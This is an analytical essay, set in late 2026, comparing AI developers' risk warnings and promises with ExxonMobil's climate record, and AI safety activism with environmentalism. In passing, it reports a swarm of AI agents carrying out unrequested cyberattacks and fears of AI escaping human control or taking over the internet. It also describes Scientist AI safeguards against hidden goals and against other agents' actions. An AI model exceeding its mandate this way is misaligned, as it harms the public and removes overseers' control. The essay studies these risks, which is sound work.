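Alexander answers that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years left for safety work. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave alignment researchers twenty years. After OpenAI's advances, and the money and competition they attracted, the forecast moved to 2031, which left eight. Alexander compares this to ExxonMobil inventing a super-oil that floods every major city by 2031, when environmentalists had been planning to have solar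 power ready in 2045. He thought the change in the forecast was probably an overreaction. If the new forecast is right, though, a year of research on the newer models would have to be worth two and a half years on the old ones to make up for the lost time.

OpenAI argued in its statement that releasing weaker systems gives people, institutions and researchers time to adapt, and that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. Alexander replied that a company that really wanted this would release one model, wait for society to adapt, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

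He then guessed at the better arguments behind the policy. One is that careful companies should keep their lead until near the end and use it then, when researchers would have truly dangerous systems to study. Another is that fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so later progress depends on huge, conspicuous computers, which makes a sudden jump less likely. A third is that an early, survivable accident might frighten governments into acting in time.

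All three depend on the early sacrifice bringing a later benefit, and Alexander doubted that it would. DeepMind and OpenAI each thought they had a lead, but OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and competitors matched OpenAI's language models within months. The alignment researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also relied on companies starting to act responsibly just when their products became most valuable.

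By late 2026 Alexander seemed more open to such a plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the change in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that worried employees of AI companies should quit and go public. As Buterin tells it, Alexander opposes this because he wants to leave room for a plan in which the careful companies move as fast as they can to build the dangerous systems first, then use their lead to make those systems safe before release. Buterin thinks this is in practice the ordinary argument for racing. Alexander's objection from 2023 still applies, because the plan works only if the lead lasts and the company uses it for safety.

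### Where is the threshold?

The threshold objection has another weakness. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman points out that most harms from AI, such as spam, job losses and automated crime, grow gradually, as the harms of warming do. The big exception is the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so a company that plans to become careful just before reaching it may act too late.

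This also makes promises hard to enforce. OpenAI's charter said the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and would help the rival instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start, but asked who would decide what the chance was, what counted as AGI, and which rivals were safety-conscious enough. He wanted firmer triggers, like a legally binding promise by ExxonMobil to change course when warming passes 1.5°C.

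Newman lists measurement among the main differences between AI and climate change. Scientists can measure warming objectively, but not AI's capabilities, and still less its risks. Any limit on the size of a model would be somewhat arbitrary. The 1.5°C limit is also arbitrary, in Newman's view, but everybody can agree on when the world has reached it. A historian who wanted to repeat the Exxon study on an AI company would face the same measurement problem. Supran and colleagues could score forecasts from 1982 against the forty years of temperatures that followed. A historian could not similarly score an executive's private estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't.

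### Companies that announce the danger

The most important difference from Exxon is that leading AI companies announce the risk themselves. Newman had noticed by 2023 that many AI practitioners openly said AI posed a serious problem, while for much of the climate movement's history few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged that climate change was a problem. The contrast has since become much sharper.

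In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow their development of more capable AI. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but the limits on speed would need other companies and governments to take part.

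Amodei also wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to the argument for saving up a lead and slowing down later, and it conflicts with what alignment researchers were telling Alexander that year. But one company's leader has now said, in effect, that the time to slow down has come.

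In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on self-improving AI. Being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but Amodei conceded that it "also accelerates the field". He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has the same weakness as ExxonMobil's imagined pledge, because it depends on what the company comes to believe. Outsiders can't easily check that, though they can check whether evaluators have been let into the building.

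On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would share these limits, which could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

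AI companies' warnings could be a sales technique. Kayser-Bril argues that the companies have reversed the tobacco strategy by flooding public debate with possible future harms, where cigarette makers sowed doubt about present ones. Alexander answered this kind of suspicion in October 2026. His evidence that outsiders are just as worried includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Amodei's warnings also predate Anthropic by years.

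This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the concern, but weaker evidence about how they use it, since a sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders believe what they say, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's question is whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

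### Warnings and lobbying

A company can tell the truth about a danger and still fight rules that would reduce it. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The same day, JB Branch, AI policy director at the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the companies in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* of asking government for help while spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. He added in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* that the industry had argued for years that regulation would let China win the AI race.

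The lobbying figures are large but not very specific. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) reports that AI lobbying grew 265% over three years. In 2025 software and services companies accounted for 1,448 lobbyists, about 30% of the total, so most AI lobbyists worked for other sectors. The number of lobbyists also doesn't show who lobbied for stricter rules and who lobbied against them. Political spending is somewhat more revealing. In an April letter to Democratic members of Congress, Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, accused AI-funded political committees of trying to override state laws that protect children and consumers.

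The closest parallel to Exxon's conduct may be in a different part of the AI industry. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that fears about AI are a paid influence campaign, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. If he is right about the insiders, some people in the industry are casting doubt on a danger that others in it are warning about. That would resemble the oil industry's campaign, but it would be unfair to blame Amodei for it without evidence that Anthropic took part.

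AI companies also disclose more than Exxon did. In *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*, Public Citizen relied on six further incidents that OpenAI itself had made public, though a company can choose which incidents to reveal. The case against Exxon rests on internal documents that took almost four decades to come out, and in 1985 few outsiders could have compared what its executives were hearing with what the company later told the public. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop the development of systems that they say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. If that case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could bring out similar internal documents.

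Such records might show that an AI company privately expected much worse harm than it admitted. Without them, the comparison with Exxon doesn't support a charge of concealment, though it still gives reason to distrust any company that promises to become careful later, especially if the company itself decides when to start.

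## Progress without AGI, and a movement outside the industry

Heninger himself recommends asking of each goal, such as eradicating disease, whether to build AGI for it or work on it directly. This approach doesn't rely on AI companies keeping promises. He also wonders how much computing power anyone needs to colonise the stars.

AGI could easily be the quickest way to reach a goal and also the most dangerous. Suppose it would cure malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, but had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 800 million lives, so AGI would be the better choice only if direct research took over 1,300 years longer to find a cure.

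But asking about one goal at a time, such as curing malaria, makes AGI look worse than it is, because its builders would take the risk once and then use the system for everything. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AGI could prevent all of these deaths, the break-even delay would fall to about 13 years. This estimate assumes that AGI would end ageing, and it leaves out the future generations who would never live if humanity died out. Heninger allows for asking about all the goals together, which is the fairer version of his test.

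### The case that superintelligence is necessary

The best argument against Heninger is in an essay he cites, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022). Soares and Bensinger argue that intelligence helps solve problems of every kind, and that having more of it can mean finding a solution quickly instead of never. People can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, so a mind that could attend to millions of complex thoughts at once might discover ways of living that people never would. They therefore expect that giving up superintelligence altogether would make the future "orders of magnitude worse".

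Bensinger asked Soares for odds on how well the long-term future would go in several scenarios, and Soares gave some off the cuff. A "strong utopia" realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. As percentages, his odds are:

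| Scenario | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans build aligned superintelligence | ~100% | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Humans never build superintelligence | 3% | 15% | 21% | 61% |
| Humans never build it, and no aliens overpower them | 14% | 68% | 3% | 15% |
| Humans build misaligned superintelligence | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% | ~100% |

Soares's view of how humanity would fare without superintelligence depends heavily on aliens. He gives 4-to-1 odds that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower a humanity that never built it. He expects the nearest ones to be more than 100 million light-years away, so they hardly affect whether to spend the next century on direct work, though they are a reason not to renounce superintelligence forever. Without the aliens, he gives humans an 82% chance of at least a weak utopia, which they would reach by doing slowly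 what a superintelligence would have done quickly. He gives a strong utopia 14%, so by his own estimates superintelligence isn't strictly necessary even for that.

Heninger's goals are also more modest, since a world with long lives, plenty of energy and no disease could still fall well short of Soares's top category. Soares and Bensinger support delaying AGI until somebody can align it, and object only to giving up superintelligence permanently. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the title suggests, except that Soares sees no plausible future in which humanity never builds superintelligence.

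Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that almost all the greatest gains in human welfare came from applying intelligence to new technology, so a superintelligence that people could steer might bring a degree of flourishing that is otherwise impossible. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* also argues that without AI the gains of the coming decades "look much harder to come by". That is probably true, but it is an argument for some kind of AI, and progress without AGI can still involve a lot of AI.

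### Tools in place of AGI

Heninger doesn't name an AI counterpart to solar panels, but others have since proposed some. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and capability. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A small language model is general but weak. Aguirre would prohibit systems that fully combine all three properties, partly by capping the computing power that developers may use. Companies could still build other kinds, with more care as they approach the limit. For systems that act on their own, he wants a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other dangerous industries.

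Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer this way, and considers this a real drawback. He answers that humanity can still build AGI later, once somebody finds a safe way, but can't undo a catastrophe. Almost everyone would still benefit, he says, though that leaves out the people who die in the meantime.

The proposal is also out of date. Aguirre thought the tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time, but the best systems of late 2026 are far more powerful. He still supported the general idea in May 2026, when he argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

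Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more technical proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals in the world. Scientists would give it data, and it would generate competing theories and assign each a probability, favouring short theories that predict the data well. It would then look for the experiment likely to reduce the uncertainty most. People would run that experiment and feed the results into the next round.

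For example, suppose two theories of a cancer are equally likely. If both predict that a drug will shrink half of all tumours, researchers can't learn which theory is right by trying the drug. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, testing a single tumour gives 0.53 bits of information on average, about half of the one bit needed to settle the question. A system can do this calculation without having any goal of its own.

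Bengio and colleagues add several safeguards against hidden goals. The system would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it what would happen if nobody acted on its answer, so that it couldn't make a prediction come true by announcing it. A theory with a hidden agenda would also need to be longer than one without, and every ten extra bits would divide its starting probability by 1,024. The researchers still want more work on whether goals could emerge anyway, and they warn that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the danger.

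Only part of this proposal matches the alternative Heninger wants. Bengio and colleagues think specialised systems might be sufficient for most scientific work, at least "for now". But they also want to use Scientist AI to block dangerous actions by other AI agents, which is more like fitting a scrubber to a coal plant than replacing it. Eventually, they want it to help people build superintelligence more safely.

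### General and specialised systems in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against relying on specialised tools. Mowshowitz described in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that the company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

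A model that can work on thousands of different problems is a generalist, at least within mathematics. Specialised software played a supporting role. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

In medicine the evidence is more mixed. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. MAI-DxO is specialised for diagnosis, but the version Microsoft introduced in 2025 worked by directing general language models to act as a panel of doctors. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a much purer example of a specialised system, and Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding as the best-known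 success of AI for science.

So general models already beat the direct route in some kinds of research, especially where the work is nearly all thinking and a computer can check the answer. This is weaker evidence that they would do so in disease or energy research, where people also have to develop treatments, run trials and build power plants.

Refusing AGI is also becoming harder to define. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), some tech commenters decided in the last days of 2025 that AGI had already arrived, after updates to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anyone who agrees with them can still follow Heninger's advice, but only by declining to build more powerful or more autonomous systems.

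### Could safer AI win on price?

Falling prices eventually helped environmentalists who wanted alternative energy. A solar panel cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, when Newman wrote *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. By 2023, solar power was cheaper than coal, so even a power company that doesn't care about the climate will buy it. Newman thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to have this advantage over unsafe AI.

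One reason to agree with Heninger is that careless developers can copy any safety technique that saves money and skip the ones that cost money, so careful developers will rarely be able to undercut them. Specialised tools have somewhat better prospects. A hospital that only wants software to read scans may find a small system cheaper to run and easier to test than a general one. But while solar panels can replace coal plants because both produce electricity, a scan reader can't replace a system that does nearly everything. A collection of separate tools also becomes less attractive as a customer wants to automate more work.

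Governments could change the prices through liability rules like the ones Aguirre wants, which would charge developers for harm much as a carbon tax charges for emissions. Newman points out that carbon pricing proved hard to enact, and that progress on climate came instead from an ugly mixture of subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants. He suggests that restrictions on nuclear proliferation may be a better model for AI, since governments can impose them without waiting for a cheaper substitute. He also thinks AI policy has some advantages over climate policy. AI safety costs very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, and red tape now mostly holds up green energy projects, whereas in AI it would slow the dangerous technology along with useful applications.

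The LessWrong reader who replied to Heninger in 2023 thought society depended so little on AI that giving it up altogether would be bearable. For the economy as a whole, that is probably still true. Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". A sudden stop would do more than reverse that rise in output, because so much investment depends on the boom continuing. Security is a bigger problem, because a country that gave up AI while others kept it would face AI-enabled cyberattacks without AI-enabled defences.

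The reader who defended degrowth researchers on the AI Impacts blog recommended an essay by the economist Timothée Parrique. That reader and Heninger could both be right, since Heninger was writing about degrowth environmentalists in general. Heninger's comparison depends only on these environmentalists rejecting abundant energy as a goal, which the reader didn't dispute.

### What environmentalism got wrong

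Heninger returned to the environmental movement to study its politics in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024), which shows that the divide between Republicans and Democrats is fairly new. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely to say that the country spent too little on the environment. The gap closed by the end of the 1980s, then opened widely as Republican support collapsed. The parties were 15 points apart in 1997 on whether global warming would seriously threaten their way of life, and more than 50 points apart in 2021.

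A 2021 Pew survey asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the US as in any other country, and seven countries had no significant gap. France and South Korea are about as partisan as the US overall, but are barely divided on this issue. Heninger concludes that the American divide came from choices that particular people made.

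*Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger's post on the AI Impacts blog, highlights two defeats for environmentalists. The "BTU tax" proposed in 1993 would have taxed energy (measured in British thermal units) rather than greenhouse gases, with exemptions for favoured industries. Newt Gingrich's Republicans campaigned against it and won the House of Representatives. In 1997 the Clinton administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, even though the whole Senate had already rejected it. Heninger thinks both proposals were badly designed and made it easier for politicians to rally against environmentalism. He thinks the choices of fossil fuel companies, which publicly cast doubt on climate science, were more blameworthy than those of environmentalists, but activists have more control over their own choices.

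The partisan divide hurt the environmental movement. In *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (2024), Heninger counted far more major environmental laws and amendments from the 1960s to the 1980s than in later decades. Presidents also began to undo each other's work. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it, and Biden rejoined.

Michael Goff, who commented on the post in June 2026, doubted that partisanship caused the slowdown and thought polarisation was largely inevitable, because Republicans have always been the party of business. The international surveys count against polarisation being inevitable, since other countries have pro-business parties too. But Goff has a point about the slowdown, because opponents may simply have become better at stopping environmental laws. The biggest US climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed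 with no Republican votes, so a partisan movement can still pass major laws. Keeping them intact is harder, and Congress cut back many of the law's clean energy subsidies in 2025.

AI safety in 2024 felt to Heninger like environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, with broad public sympathy and few fixed opinions. His most important advice is to make allies in both parties. He also advises activists to avoid taking positions on unrelated issues and to recruit people who are culturally very different from those already working on AI safety. The last recommendation fits his 2023 post, since outsiders would be less likely to share the field's hopes for AGI or to be friends with developers. He cautions that he is drawing on the history of only one movement.

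In 2023, Richard Ngo had warned of a different danger in becoming more like environmentalists. He feared that a popular movement would drive away skilled researchers and oppose some of the most valuable safety work, as many environmentalists have opposed nuclear power. His example was a critic who worried that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, would mainly help companies look safe. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, which he disclosed prominently after a reader asked him to. Another reader replied that environmentalism had also moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done this well, but thought alignment research was less limited by money, and its progress is also harder to measure. He still saw value in public campaigns for strong rules.

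Ngo's concern is a reason to be careful about what new recruits campaign against, but it doesn't show that the movement should stay small. Activists have similar disagreements. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, said that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who misunderstand the situation, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at Social Change Lab, thinks technical experts underestimate the public. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US welcomes people with many different worries about AI, but wants to avoid climate-style polarisation "at all costs".

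By late 2026 AI had become a bitter political issue, though not yet one that divided cleanly by party. Trump had already rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes those who don't. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay from before the 2026 midterm elections, warns that AI safety is starting to look left-wing. But when a commenter proposed an alliance with the left, the essay's author named Republicans who are worried about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. Toby Tremlett, who recommended Heninger's post to readers again in June 2026, also thought most of the opposing camps still crossed party lines.

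Local politics supports the same conclusion. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution rather than AGI. But American environmentalism also began with local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and a river fire in Ohio. Heninger recommends local campaigns because they tend to create partnerships between people who vote differently.
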